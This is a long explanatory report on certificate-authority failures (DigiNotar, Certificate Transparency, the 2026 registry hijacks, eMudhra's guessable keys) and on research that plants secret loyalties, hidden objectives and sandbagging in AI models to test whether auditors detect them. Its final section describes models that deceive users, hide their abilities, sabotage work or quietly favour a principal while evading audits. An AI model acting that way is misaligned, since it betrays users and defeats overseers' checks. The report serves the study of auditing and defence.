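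DigiNotar's last audit report dated from March 2011. The auditor was PricewaterhouseCoopers, according to ACM's *Beslissing op bezwaar beeindiging registratie Diginotar*, a decision on the end of the company's registration. The telecoms regulator, OPTA, demanded the report only on 31 August, after the scandal had become public. OPTA supervised qualified certificates but not website certificates, the kind used in the attack.

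The March audit could not have found a break-in that happened in June, but it could have found the shared Windows domain or the lack of a separate log server, if DigiNotar was already set up that way. The larger weakness was that the ministry and the regulator, which counted as additional checks, had no evidence of their own and repeated the auditor's verdict. Similarly, five rebuilders will confirm the same bad package if they all use the same tampered tool. The Gmail user had a separate source of information, because Chrome's makers knew what Google's certificates should look like without asking any CA.

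### One weak CA and every website

Google had not ordered a certificate from DigiNotar, and the intruder did not need to touch Google's servers or steal its private key. Any CA in the root store can vouch for any site, so a careless CA puts a website at risk even if the site's owner uses a different, more careful one.

For software packages, an installer can demand that at least k of n rebuilders agree. The browsers' rule for certificates was the same with k set to 1, so the attacker could pick the weakest of the n. Suppose a root store contains 100 CAs, and each has a 1% chance of a serious breach in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of them suffers a breach is

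1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%

With 200 such CAs it would be about 87%. Each additional CA gives the attacker another target, whereas each additional compiler used in diverse double-compiling makes the attacker's task harder.

The rule is convenient because a website can change its CA overnight without asking any browser maker, and browsers do not need a record of which CA each website has chosen. Pinning solves the problem for sites whose details the browser maker builds in, which is easy when the same company owns the browser and the site. Major browsers later adopted a more general solution by requiring certificates to appear in public logs.

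The danger was already visible in March 2011, when somebody obtained false certificates from Comodo, another CA. The blog post *DigiNotar* reports that nine were issued through an Italian reseller in an attack from an Iranian address, and notes that the trust model was weak regardless of who the attacker was. The Comodo case shows that websites also depend on the security of CAs' resellers, because the attacker had to get past only one of them.

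### Evidence linking the two attacks

One of the intruder's scripts on a DigiNotar server contained a boastful message ending with "Janam Fadaye Rahbar", which reportedly means "I will sacrifice my soul for my leader". The same phrase had appeared after the Comodo breach. This suggests that the same attacker was behind both breaches, but it is weak evidence on its own, since the press had covered the Comodo attacker's statements in March and an imitator could have copied the phrase.

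Threatpost's *Final Report on DigiNotar Hack Shows Total Compromise of CA Servers* reports that someone using the name ComodoHacker claimed responsibility for the attacks on both DigiNotar and Comodo. ComodoHacker also published a program signed with the false Google certificate, which is much stronger evidence than the claim because signing the program required the certificate's private key. Whoever posted it was the DigiNotar intruder or had received the key from the intruder. The signed program does not prove that the same person attacked Comodo, but it makes that claim more believable.

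The intruder normally connected through other people's computers, but forgot to do so on 24 July and exposed the address of a home or office internet line in Iran before correcting the mistake five seconds later. The same address had been used to check a false Yahoo certificate less than two hours after the certificate was created. Another Iranian address was used in the break-in and for the first three checks of the Google certificate, which connects the intruder with the later interception. Hoogstraaten and colleagues conclude that the perpetrator was in Iran. They leave open whether one person or several carried out the attacks, and their public report does not identify anyone or show that a government was involved.

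### The takeover and its cost

On 30 August DigiNotar told Govcert that only certificates under its own brand were affected, and for the rest of that week the government assured its customers that, as far as anyone knew, PKIoverheid was safe. On the afternoon of Friday 2 September, Fox-IT reported that it could no longer rule out false government certificates. Ministers met that evening and agreed with DigiNotar's American owner, Vasco, that the state would take over running the company. In the middle of the night the interior minister told the press that he could not guarantee that government websites were reliable.

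Most browser makers then withdrew their trust in DigiNotar, if they had not already done so. This protected users in Iran, but removing a CA from the root stores also disables the certificates of its honest customers. Microsoft planned to block DigiNotar in a Windows update on Tuesday 6 September. Dutch officials feared that this would interrupt payments and other traffic between computers, and had no complete list of who used the certificates or for what. According to Inspectie Veiligheid en Justitie, calling the certificates safe would have destroyed trust if Microsoft then blocked them, but calling them unsafe could have caused the disruption officials wanted to avoid. Microsoft agreed to make the update optional in the Netherlands for one week. This gave more time to replace the certificates, but left Dutch users who did not install the update exposed for longer.

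The affected services included the tax administration and DigiD, the system citizens use to log in to government websites. The government declared DigiD safe again for existing users on 6 September. The vehicle registration authority lost its connection with post offices, and the chambers of commerce had trouble issuing export documents online. Seven teams of specialists travelled to municipalities that could not replace their certificates on their own. Lawyers alone had about 13,000 certificates to replace. A member of the Tweede Kamer called the incident the biggest Dutch government IT problem ever to become public.

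The authorities' actions also conflicted. The interior ministry wanted a gradual move to other CAs, but on 14 September OPTA ended DigiNotar's registration for qualified certificates, which forced the company to revoke them. According to Dirkx, affected parties, including other government bodies, took OPTA to court. The Dutch Safety Board also investigated and found that the heads of public organisations were much too remote from digital security issues, Computable reported in 2012.

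DigiNotar filed for bankruptcy on 19 September, three weeks after the forum post, and the court in Haarlem declared it bankrupt the next day. Most of its remaining public certificates became invalid on 1 November. Those used by the tax administration stayed valid; the administration had taken extra precautions and accepted the remaining risk.

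## Certificate Transparency and the certificate failures of October 2026

Engineers at Google responded to the DigiNotar breach by designing Certificate Transparency (CT), a system of public, append-only logs in which certificates must appear before major browsers accept them. They published the specification in 2013. Chrome has required CT for all new website certificates since April 2018. Apple's Safari began requiring it later that year, and Firefox followed on desktop computers in 2025.

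Two unrelated certificate failures became public in October 2026. Attackers had taken over the registries that manage the domain endings of Ghana, Sierra Leone and American Samoa, and used them to obtain certificates for Google's domains from CAs that had followed their own rules. Two weeks later, an outsider showed that anyone could calculate eight private keys belonging to the Indian CA eMudhra.

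### From the CA to the log to the browser

Suppose the bookshop in the earlier example orders a new certificate. With CT, the order goes through these steps:

1. The CA checks that the shop controls its domain. It then prepares a precertificate, which has the same contents as the planned certificate plus a marker that makes browsers reject it.
2. The CA submits the precertificate to several logs. Google, Cloudflare, Let's Encrypt and a few other organisations run them. A log checks that the precertificate comes from a CA it recognises, but not whether the bookshop ordered it.
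3. Each log returns a signed receipt, known as a signed certificate timestamp. The receipt commits the log's operator to adding the entry to the public log within a fixed time, traditionally 24 hours.
4. The CA puts the receipts into the final certificate, signs it and delivers it to the shop.
5. A customer's browser checks the signatures on the receipts as well as the chain of CAs. Chrome requires at least two receipts from logs with different operators, and a third if the certificate is valid for more than 180 days. Without them, the customer sees an error page.
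6. Programs called monitors download every new log entry and sort the entries by domain. The bookshop can subscribe to email alerts, some of them free. If it learns of a certificate that it didn't order, it can ask the CA to revoke it.

If browsers had enforced CT in 2011, the DigiNotar intruder would have had to publish the false Google certificate to use it, and Google could have seen it in July instead of in late August.

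The browser normally relies on the receipts instead of looking up the log entry, because a lookup would slow down the connection and tell the log's operator which sites the user visits. An attacker who controlled a CA and two log operators could therefore use a false certificate that never appeared in public. Before CT, controlling a single CA was enough to do this. It is still enough for an attacker who doesn't mind the certificate becoming public, for example because the attack will be over before anyone reads the log.

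### The hash tree

The DigiNotar intruder deleted records from the company's databases. A CT log uses a hash tree, which the cryptographer Ralph Merkle invented in 1979, to make this kind of deletion evident. Take a log with only eight certificates, and write h1 to h8 for their hashes. The log's software hashes them in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, until only one hash is left:

```
h12 = hash(h1, h2)     h34 = hash(h3, h4)
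h56 = hash(h5, h6)     h78 = hash(h7, h8)

h1234 = hash(h12, h34)     h5678 = hash(h56, h78)

top = hash(h1234, h5678)
```

The operator regularly signs and publishes the top hash. If the operator later alters certificate 3, h3 changes, and so do h34, h1234 and the top hash. Anyone who kept the old signed top hash can then prove that the operator tampered with the log.

The tree also makes it cheap to prove that a certificate is in the log. Someone who wants to confirm this for certificate 3 does not need the other seven certificates, only h4, h12 and h5678. With these three hashes, the checker can work upwards:

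- Hash certificate 3 to get h3.
- Combine h3 with h4 to get h34.
- Combine h12 with h34 to get h1234.
- Combine h1234 with h5678, and compare the result with the signed top hash.

Three hashes are enough for eight certificates because 2³ = 8. Each time the log doubles, the proof grows by one hash. Since 2³⁰ = 1,073,741,824, a proof for one entry among a billion takes about 30 hashes. At 32 bytes each, that is 960 bytes, less than a typical certificate.

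A similar proof shows that a log has only grown. If the log grows from eight entries to sixteen, the new top hash is the hash of the old top hash and the combined hash of entries 9 to 16. A monitor that saved the old top hash needs only that combined hash to confirm that the first eight entries are unchanged. Most other sizes take a few more hashes.

A dishonest operator could still keep two trees, showing one to the bookshop's monitor and the other to everybody else. Each tree would pass every test on its own. People who see different trees can detect the deception only by comparing the trees' top hashes, so the defence again depends on observers who get their information separately. Chrome helps by checking a small sample of the receipts it encounters against Google's own record of the logs.

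### Somebody has to read the logs

CT reveals a false certificate but does not prevent one. The logs accept it because a log entry means only that a recognised CA signed the certificate, and browsers accept it if it carries valid receipts. Users are at risk until somebody notices the entry and convinces the CA to revoke the certificate, and the revocation reaches their browsers.

Usually only the domain's owner can tell that an entry is false. If a certificate for the bookshop appears from a CA it has never used, an outsider will probably assume that the shop has changed its supplier. Most small businesses don't know that the logs exist. For large ones, many departments and hosting companies order certificates, so one unfamiliar entry among thousands doesn't look alarming.

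Even experts miss log entries. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for a large share of all websites, runs CT logs and offers its customers certificate alerts. In September 2025 it admitted that it had overlooked 12 certificates for 1.1.1.1, the address of its own DNS service. The Croatian CA Fina had been issuing them without permission since February 2024, for what it said were internal tests. The certificates had been in the public logs the whole time, but Cloudflare's alerts did not cover certificates for numerical addresses.

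### How browser makers discipline CAs

When someone finds a false or faulty certificate, the CA is expected to explain the cause in a public report on Mozilla's bug tracker and say how it will prevent it from happening again. Browser makers can remove a CA that keeps failing. Hardly anyone buys certificates that browsers reject, so removal usually ends the CA's business with websites.

Google used this power in May 2025, when it announced that Chrome would stop trusting new certificates from Chunghwa Telecom of Taiwan and Netlock of Hungary. It cited a pattern of broken rules and unfulfilled promises to improve, not any particular attack. The change applied to certificates whose earliest receipt was dated after 31 July 2025. Older ones continued to work until they expired, so the two CAs' customers had time to find another supplier.

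Browser makers could not have made such a distinction with DigiNotar, because a CA sets the date in its own certificates, and one facing removal might backdate them. Mozilla found in 2016 that the Chinese CA WoSign had backdated certificates to get round a ban on an outdated hash function. With CT, the log's operator sets the date on the receipt, so a CA can't backdate a certificate without that operator's help.

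Critics object that this gives a few companies too much power. Google, Apple, Microsoft and Mozilla, all American, decide which CAs most of the world can use, and a CA they reject has no independent body to appeal to. They can make a foreign government's website unreachable for most visitors. Google also runs its own CA, which competes with the companies Google judges.

The European Union has limited this power somewhat. A 2024 regulation requires browsers to recognise certain website certificates from providers that national authorities have approved. Hundreds of researchers had warned that browser makers might have to keep trusting a CA they knew was unsafe. The final text lets browser makers act after a security breach if they give the authorities their reasons.

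The objection is right about accountability, but it is hard to name a better judge. The Dutch authorities relied on DigiNotar's auditor, and during the crisis they also had an interest in keeping the company's certificates working. Browser makers depend less on any single CA, publish their reasons and sometimes disagree with one another. Of the four browser makers, only Microsoft trusted Fina, so Chrome and Firefox users were never exposed to its certificates for 1.1.1.1. Publishing reasons does less to resolve Google's conflict of interest, because a rival CA that thinks Google's decision unfair still has to persuade Google.

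### Three hijacked registries

A registry keeps the master list for a domain ending such as .gh. When a computer looks up google.com.gh, the registry's records determine which name servers answer, so anyone who can change those records can redirect the domain. In late September 2026, attackers did this at the registries for .gh (Ghana), .sl (Sierra Leone) and .as (American Samoa).

They then asked several CAs for certificates. A CA typically tests whether an applicant controls a domain by giving them a random value to publish in the domain's DNS records and then looking it up. The attackers passed this test because their name servers were now answering for the domains, which let them publish the value. Google's *Chrome's Response to Recent ccTLD Registry Hijacks* (2026) found no reason to believe the CAs had done anything wrong, and reported that nobody had broken into Google's systems.

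The CAs' checks ran as designed, but on false input. Since 2025, CAs have had to repeat the lookup from several places on the internet, which protects against an attacker who diverts traffic near one of them. The repeated lookups did not help here because the false answer started at the registry and was the same everywhere.

Google did not say which of its domains the attackers targeted, but the logs show them. Domain Brief's *Angreifer kapern .gh, .sl und .as und erhalten Zertifikate für Google-Domains* lists the following certificates. All are from Let's Encrypt except an additional one for google.com.sl from ZeroSSL, a service of the CA Sectigo.

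| Issued | Domains | Revoked |
|---|---|---|
| 22 September | google.com.gh, youtube.com.gh | 26 September |
| 25 September | google.sl, google.com.sl, youtube.sl | 1 October (the ZeroSSL certificate on 26 September) |
| 27 September | google.as, youtube.as | 1 October |

The first revocations came a day before the attackers obtained certificates for the .as domains. Revoking a certificate does not stop attackers from targeting another registry.

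Published counts of the certificates differ because they include different domains. The table covers only seven Google domains. CircleID's *DNS Hijacks Across Three ccTLDs Linked to 32 Unauthorized HTTPS Certificates* reports that the technology news site iTnews counted 32 by comparing the logs with Chrome's list of blocked certificates. That total includes certificates for other organisations, among them one that Cloudflare's CA issued for a domain of another large technology company. CircleID notes that nobody else has reproduced the figure. The true number may be higher, because the method finds only certificates that Chrome had already blocked. Most of the certificates in each hijack were issued within about 90 minutes.

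Google first blocked the certificates for its own domains and then used the logs to look for other victims. *Attackers Hijack Three ccTLDs to Obtain Google Certificates* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the other victims included leading global brands and widely used online services. Google also blocked the attackers' certificates for those victims' domains and contacted the owners where it could. Without public logs, each owner would have had to discover the attack alone, or each CA would have had to search its own records.

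However, Google could not rule out that it had missed some affected domains and warned that blocking in Chrome does not reliably protect people who use other software. A false certificate for a famous brand stands out if it was issued during the 90 minutes of a hijack, but one for a small company in Accra looks like an ordinary renewal to outsiders. The company can recognise it in the logs. The logs don't record whether the attackers used the certificates to intercept anyone's traffic.

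Google mainly advised domain owners to monitor the logs for all their domains, including regional ones they hardly use. It also recommended a CAA record, a DNS entry in which an owner states which CAs may issue certificates for the domain. The owner can further restrict issuance to one customer account at a CA. The record is useless during a DNS hijack, because the attacker can change it. Once the owner regains control, a strict CAA record stops the attacker from ordering more certificates by relying on an earlier successful domain check, which CAs may reuse for a time.

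Browser makers and CAs are also shortening how long certificates last and how long CAs can reuse domain checks. Under a schedule they agreed in 2025, a website certificate issued since March 2026 can last at most 200 days. From 2029 the limit will be 47 days, and a CA will be able to reuse a domain check for only 10 days.

### eMudhra's eight private keys

The CAs in the registry hijacks had sound keys but received false information, whereas eMudhra's keys were worthless. In April 2025 the company created eight intermediate CAs, six for website certificates and two for signing software. The following month Sectigo also signed certificates for all eight, so software that trusted a particular Sectigo root accepted them too.

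Their keys belonged to a type that uses an elliptic curve. The private key is a whole number, d. The public key is a point on the curve, which anyone can compute by starting from a fixed, publicly known point G and adding it to itself by the curve's special rules of arithmetic:

public key = d × G = G + G + … + G (d times)

Computing d from the public key is impractical if d is large and random. On the curve that eMudhra used, d should be up to 384 bits long, or about 116 decimal digits. The best known method would take roughly 2¹⁹² steps, far more than any computer could perform.

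*Eight Bits of Trust; eMudhra's CA keys cracked in milliseconds* (Helme, 2026) explains that each of eMudhra's eight private keys consisted of 47 bytes of zeros followed by a single byte with another value. One private key was the number 4, so its public key was G + G + G + G, where G is a publicly known point on the elliptic curve. The others were 56, 66, 115, 155, 156, 230 and 237. An attacker could find a private key by computing G, 2 × G, 3 × G and so on until the result matched the public key in the certificate, which takes at most 255 attempts. Helme recovered all eight keys on a laptop in less than a second.

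Someone who goes by the name Wayne discovered this. On 17 October 2026 he sent the browser makers the message "We have a problem here", signed with each of the eight private keys, according to *eMudhra Intermediate CA Compromise* (2026). The browser makers could confirm that he had the keys, without having to trust him, by checking the signatures against eMudhra's public certificates, because only someone with the private keys could have produced them.

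### What the auditors missed

eMudhra has explained the cause on Mozilla's bug tracker, and shenetworks (2026), in *How Does a Private Key End Up Being 4?*, summarises the explanation. CAs generate important keys in a formal procedure called a key ceremony. On the day in question, eMudhra used a modified procedure because it wanted to test moving keys between data centres. A bug in the test produced a second, weak set of keys with almost the same names as the proper ones, and the weak keys ended up in the certificates.

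A month later, in May 2025, eMudhra published revocation lists with invalid signatures for six of the new CAs. The company had signed the lists with the strong keys, while the certificates contained the weak ones. It signed the lists again with the weak keys, and the error disappeared. Mozilla's bug report on the weak-key incident, *eMudhra*, links to an earlier report about the invalid signatures, which is marked "resolved fixed". The invalid signatures were a warning that eMudhra had confused the two sets of keys, and a proper search for the cause would probably have found the weak keys about 17 months before Wayne did.

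eMudhra said the keys also passed two independent audits, according to Greig (2026), in *Indian tech company eMudhra announces withdrawal from certificate business after security incident*. An auditor who checked only the form of the certificates would have found nothing wrong, since 4 × G is a valid point on the curve. The problem shows only if someone tries small numbers as the private key. That test is trivial, but evidently neither the auditors nor Sectigo ran it, so their verdicts covered less than the people relying on them assumed.

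The certificates were public, but that didn't help until somebody thought of the right test. *How I almost found the eMudhra d=4 Private Key* (Hanno, 2026) describes how another checker came close to finding the key. Hanno develops badkeys, a free tool that recognises insecure public keys, and regularly runs it on a public collection that includes all intermediate CA certificates in current use. In November 2025 the programmer Theo Buehler suggested that badkeys should look for elliptic-curve keys with small private values. Hanno liked the idea and had even written a script that generated the keys for values up to 16, so he already had the public key for d = 4 on his laptop.

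If he had added the script's output to his list of bad keys, the next scan would have found one of eMudhra's CAs. Instead he looked for a more elegant method that could cover a much larger range of values. An expert recommended a suitable algorithm that December, but it was too complicated to add quickly, and he spent the following months working on a different kind of weak key. Wayne, who found the keys with another tool, told him that he had not seen Buehler's suggestion.

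### Why browsers were safe and other software was not

Anyone who had computed one of the six website keys could have made a valid certificate for any site. To use it against Chrome, Safari or an up-to-date desktop version of Firefox, the attacker would also have needed receipts from the logs. The logs would probably have issued them, because the certificate came from a recognised CA, but the forged certificate would then have been public. The logs contain no entries from these CAs for the whole period, so *eMudhra Intermediate CA Compromise* concludes that attackers cannot have targeted browsers that enforce CT.

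This is much better evidence than DigiNotar's own logs provided, because the CT logs belonged to other organisations and eMudhra's keys gave nobody control over them. Attackers could still have targeted Chrome users, but CT prevented them from doing so secretly unless two log operators cooperated. The logs show that nobody attempted a public attack.

Most other software that makes secure connections has no such protection. Helme's examples include the download tool curl and programs written in Python, Go and Java. By default they read a list of trusted CAs from a file, don't check whether a certificate has been revoked and ignore CT. An attacker could have used a forged certificate against them without the certificate appearing in any log.

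Some of this software installs other software, and many installers run what they download over a secure connection without checking a separate signature. Helme's examples include rustup, the usual installer for the Rust compiler. An attacker who could intercept the connection and forge a certificate could have delivered an altered compiler without any involvement from its developers. Automated build servers are a particularly attractive target because they download components all day and often hold signing keys.

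eMudhra's chairman stated that the incident had caused no compromises or data breaches. He cannot know this. Reading a public certificate and doing a calculation leaves no evidence, and anyone could have done so for 18 months. *eMudhra Intermediate CA Compromise* says plainly that nobody knows whether attackers exploited the keys against software that does not enforce CT.

### Three days to warn everyone else

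Jackson reports in *Compromised eMudhra Intermediate Certificates* that Mozilla received Wayne's report at 20:06 UTC on Saturday 17 October and had blocked the certificates in Firefox by 22:59. Chrome blocked the keys the same evening. According to Google's *Protecting Chrome and Android Users from Compromised eMudhra Intermediate CA Certificates* (2026), the block protected its users without an update or restart and covered every certificate that shared the keys, including those from Sectigo. Apple followed on 19 October and Microsoft on 20 October. eMudhra revoked the certificates within 14 hours.

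The browser makers kept the problem secret until 20 October while they warned the developers of other software. This was hard because Chrome's block list is public. Hanno heard rumours on 19 October, saw that Chrome had blocked keys belonging to eMudhra, and soon worked out why. An attacker watching the list could have done the same while most other software was still unprotected.

Fixes for Debian, Go, Node.js and many other systems came out within days. Each has its own list of trusted CAs, so each needed its own update. Cloudflare's *4 real?* (2026) describes how the company had to patch its own network too. *eMudhra Intermediate CA Compromise* offers test websites with certificates from the compromised CAs, so people can check whether their software is still vulnerable. An error message means the software rejects those certificates.

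Brian Fox of the security company Sonatype told Greig that most organisations have no inventory of where these lists are. He expects the problem to last longest in old releases, forgotten installations and devices with built-in software. The original certificates do not expire until April 2040, so a device that never receives an update could accept forged certificates for another 13 years.

### Why eMudhra lost its other root as well

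Mozilla removed the eMudhra root above the weak CAs from its list on 20 October. Firefox users were already safe, but many other programs copy Mozilla's list and cannot block a single intermediate. Jackson accepted that some legitimate websites would stop working in those programs until they changed their certificates. Google also removed the root from Chrome.

eMudhra had another root in Chrome's list, with no known weak keys beneath it. Browser makers and members of the public asked the company how it had generated and managed its other keys. Chrome Root Program's *Upcoming change for eMudhra CA certificates included in the Chrome Root Store* found that the answers did not convincingly show that the danger was limited to the eight known keys. It therefore announced that Chrome would reject certificates under this root if their earliest receipt was dated after 16 November 2026. Nobody had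 shown that these keys were bad. Google put the burden of proof on the CA, which is reasonable when outsiders can't inspect how it handles its keys and a mistake endangers every website.

By then eMudhra had decided to give up its worldwide website certificate business. Its chairman said the business brought in only 1% of company revenue, and blamed "social media amplification" for the scrutiny. eMudhra estimated that customers would have to replace about 30,000 certificates.

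The case also illustrates the objection to the browser makers' power. eMudhra was one of very few Indian CAs that the major browsers trusted, and India's IT ministry defended it, accusing some social media accounts of fearmongering. People told Mozilla they could no longer load two Indian government websites, one of them for registering small businesses. But the number 4 was still easy to guess, and India's own computer emergency team, CERT-In, warned that attackers could use the keys for theft and fraud.

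### Certificates that CT does not cover

Two of eMudhra's eight keys were for code signing. A code-signing certificate identifies the maker of a program, and operating systems use it to decide whether to warn a user before running it. An attacker could have used these two keys to make malicious software appear to come from a trusted company. Browsers' CT requirement applies only to website certificates, so the empty logs are not evidence of whether this happened.

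The same gap affects CAs whose keys are sound. In April 2026 DigiCert, one of the largest CAs, issued code-signing certificates that it should not have (bug 2033170 on Mozilla's tracker). The bookshop can search public logs for false certificates in its name, but a software company has no complete public record of the code-signing certificates issued in its name. It has to rely on the CA to discover and report the mistake, or on somebody finding a malicious program that carries its signature. Some software projects now keep public logs of their own releases, and researchers have proposed similar logs for AI models.

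## AI checkers tested on models with secret loyalties

Once somebody thought of trying small numbers, testing eMudhra's keys took less than a second, and nobody could dispute the answer. No similar calculation shows whose interests an AI agent serves, so researchers have planted hidden dispositions in models and counted how often human auditors and AI checkers find them. In one experiment the auditor classified every model correctly, while in another the auditors did worse than chance.

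### What counts as a secret loyalty

*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon et al., 2026) calls a model secretly loyal if somebody has deliberately caused it to advance a specific actor's interests without disclosing this to operators, auditors or users. This actor, called the principal, could be a state, a company or an executive.

An agent that books hotels has a secret loyalty if its supplier deliberately makes it prefer hotels that pay the supplier and doesn't disclose this. If the agent tells the user about the payments, the loyalty isn't secret. A preference that training produced without anyone planning it isn't a secret loyalty either, even if it leads to the same booking. The biases Finke and Casper measured may be of this unplanned kind.

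Secret loyalties vary in how broadly they are active and in how freely the model chooses its actions. The hotel agent could have any of these four:

| | The action is fixed | The model chooses the action |
|---|---|---|
| Active in certain circumstances | For trips to Rome, the agent always puts the same hotel chain first | When the user mentions a rival's agent, it does whatever seems likely to prevent a switch |
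| Active all the time | Every answer ends with a link to the supplier's shop | In every task, it looks for a chance to benefit the supplier and takes it if the user is unlikely to notice |

Thompson's backdoor had narrow triggers and fixed actions. Kwon explains in *How secret loyalty differs from standard backdoor threats* that whoever plants an ordinary backdoor decides in advance what it will do, whereas a loyalty can be just a goal, which leaves the model to work out when and how to act on it. An auditor then has no particular trigger or output to look for.

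### Grok 4 and Elon Musk's views

In July 2025, users found that Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, looked up Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI acknowledged the behaviour, called it unintended and attributed it to the model's knowledge of who had made it.

The behaviour resembles a secret loyalty, since one person's opinions specially influenced the answers and xAI had not told users to expect it. But the definition also requires intent, and such a habit could plausibly develop by accident. *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* points out that favouring its maker is a simple goal for a model that already knows who its maker is, and that loyalty to one's creator is common among the people and fictional characters in training data. Users could also see the searches, which a careful saboteur would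 have tried to hide.

None of this proves that xAI's explanation is right. The company had an obvious interest in people believing it, and outsiders could not inspect the training. If accidental loyalties turn out to be common, deliberate ones will also be easier to deny, because a company caught planting a loyalty could call it an accident.

### Two auditing games with different results

In 2025 Samuel Marks and co-authors had four human teams investigate a model without knowing its hidden objective. The model produced whatever an automatic scoring system was known to overrate, such as needless decimal places, whether or not this helped the user. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective.

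This result is encouraging, but those auditors had more access than a user has, and they succeeded after finding the training data that had implanted the objective. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) recreated the model with publicly available software in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, and simple tests based only on its answers failed to uncover the objective.

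AI auditors also found the original game hard. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (Bricken et al., 2025) reports that Anthropic's investigator agent solved it in 13% of attempts. The rate rose to 42% when the researchers ran many agents in parallel and pooled the findings, because a single agent tended to fixate on its early guesses. The researchers had used the game while developing the agent, so the agent might do worse on an unfamiliar model.

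In the second game, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) gave a team of auditors five models, two of which concealed some of their abilities during tests. Their study, *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, was led by the UK AI Security Institute. The team spent 160 person-hours on transcripts, prompts and measurements of the models' internal activity, but classified only one model correctly. It missed one of the two underperforming models and wrongly classified all three others as underperforming. Coin tosses would have classified two or three models correctly on average. The team then spent a further 80 hours in which it could also train the models, and classified two correctly.

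Hiding an ability is different from serving a principal, and the sample is small, with one team and five models. But the false accusations matter when checking for loyalty too, because a checker that accuses honest suppliers more often than dishonest ones is of no use to a buyer, however many disloyal agents it catches.

### What auditors find at five levels of knowledge

Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, tested auditing methods on models loyal to a particular person. They altered versions of Qwen-2.5, an open model from Alibaba, with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters. In certain narrow circumstances, the altered models encouraged users to commit extreme, harmful acts that would benefit one politician, but otherwise they behaved like ordinary assistants. The auditors had a real behavior to detect, since the loyalty appeared in about 70% of conversations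 designed to bring it out.

In these black-box audits, the auditor could give the models text and read their output but could not look inside them. Lamerton and Roger tried five techniques, such as asking the model directly, and collected 30 answers for each combination of technique, model and level of knowledge.

| Level | What the auditor knows | Answers that revealed the loyalty |
|---|---|---|
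| 1 | Models can have hidden objectives | 0% |
| 2 | Models can also have secret loyalties | 0% |
| 3 | The circumstances in which the loyalty shows, but not the principal | 0% |
| 4 | The principal, but not the circumstances | 0% to 17%, depending on model and technique |
| 5 | Both | Left out, because this is confirmation more than an audit |

Knowing the principal helped more than knowing the circumstances. Even so, the rates at level 4 imply that only about 21 of 450 answers, or roughly 5%, were revealing. The best result, 17%, came from directly questioning the medium-sized model.

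A rate of 5% can still be useful, because an auditor can ask hundreds of questions and the unaltered Qwen models gave no such answers at any level. However, Lamerton and Roger confirmed each finding by hand, knowing which loyalty they were looking for. Their automatic judge also flagged some harmless answers, and an auditor would have to separate these from real findings without knowing the loyalty in advance.

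Petri, Anthropic's checker, could not reliably tell the altered models from the unaltered ones at the first three levels, and giving it the principal's identity made little difference. At level 5, the loyalty appeared in 40% to 50% of its conversations with the altered models. But the smallest unaltered model gave loyal-looking answers in 70% of its conversations, so the altered models' rate was little evidence of loyalty on its own.

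Changing the name gave a clearer result. In the test with full knowledge and the five simpler techniques, the medium-sized model gave loyal answers 18% of the time for its actual principal and 4% to 8% of the time for four other people. An auditor could test a hotel agent similarly by describing two hotels, asking for a recommendation, and then swapping the owners' names. The auditor would also start at level 4, because the supplier is the obvious first suspect.

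Inspecting the training data worked better than questioning the models. Lamerton and Roger had Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, rate how worrying 100 random conversations from each of several training sets were. In a set where one conversation in eight was planted, five of the seven with the highest rating were planted. In a set where one in 32 was planted, one of the three with the highest rating was. That is about ten times better than picking at random, though three conversations are too few for a reliable estimate. A single genuine find would be enough to start an investigation. Lamerton and Roger warn that more sophisticated attacks might escape inspection. A user who buys an agent also normally has no training data to inspect.

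### AuditBench and Anthropic's test of its own audit

AuditBench is a larger collection of 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. The behaviours include a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions, a bias towards self-promotion, and giving only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. Sheshadri and colleagues had an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigate every model 16 times with each set of tools and make ten guesses at the end of each run.

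When the agent used ordinary conversation, one of its ten guesses was right in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, which had another model generate many varied prompts, raised this to 58.0%. These figures cover all 14 behaviours, and they overstate the agent's accuracy because a run counted as a success even if the other nine guesses were wrong. Every model also had something to find, so the benchmark does not measure how often the agent would report a problem in a model that had none.

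The average success rate across all the tools also varied by model, from 51.3% for the easiest group to 22.2% for the hardest. In the hardest group, no tool improved on ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points.

Giving the agent summaries of Petri's tests made it slightly worse, at 30.9%. Petri's standard scenarios at the time dealt largely with high-stakes sabotage, and the agent often pursued what Petri had flagged instead of exploring for itself. It also sometimes misread good evidence. One model became more and more enthusiastic as a conversation went on, and the summaries described this directly, but the agent mistook the enthusiasm for flattery.

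*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes a game that tested the audit Anthropic performs before releasing a model. The game used five variants of Claude Sonnet 4.5, three of which sabotaged the company's work. Anthropic's version of Petri produced about 2,100 transcripts. A human researcher then had two hours to classify the models and classified all five correctly, with more than 97% confidence in identifying each saboteur.

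The automated auditor exposed only one of the three saboteurs on its own. It had flagged the other two in individual transcripts, some of which contained explicit statements of intent to sabotage, but the software lost this evidence when it averaged and summarised thousands of conversations. The researcher found it by reading the transcripts with the most worrying scores. This is a good reason to keep a person involved, but we can learn little from it about secret loyalties, because the three saboteurs made no attempt to hide. Treutlein and colleagues suggest future work on models trained to conceal their aims.

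A model could also behave well in an audit because the conversation doesn't look real. *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, 2026) scored Petri's conversations on how hard they are to tell from genuine ones. In audits that looked for cheating on programming tasks, the average score was 4.6%, rising to 32.8% when the auditor could use instructions, tools and code from real deployments.

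### Getting the checker from someone else

In Anthropic's audit, the model, the checking tool and the human researcher all came from the same company. Kwon and colleagues recommend that governments obtain evaluation tools independently of the systems they evaluate. Research shows that an AI checker can be tampered with in training. If one company supplies both the agent and the checker, an intruder or a dishonest manager may be able to subvert both, and the checker would then approve the agent. Wheeler advises choosing a second compiler that shares no ancestor with the first for the same reason.

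In *AI Integrity*, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) suggest that the US government could buy models from several developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and have its employees use each model to check the others' work. An attacker who had subverted one developer's model would still have to get past the others.

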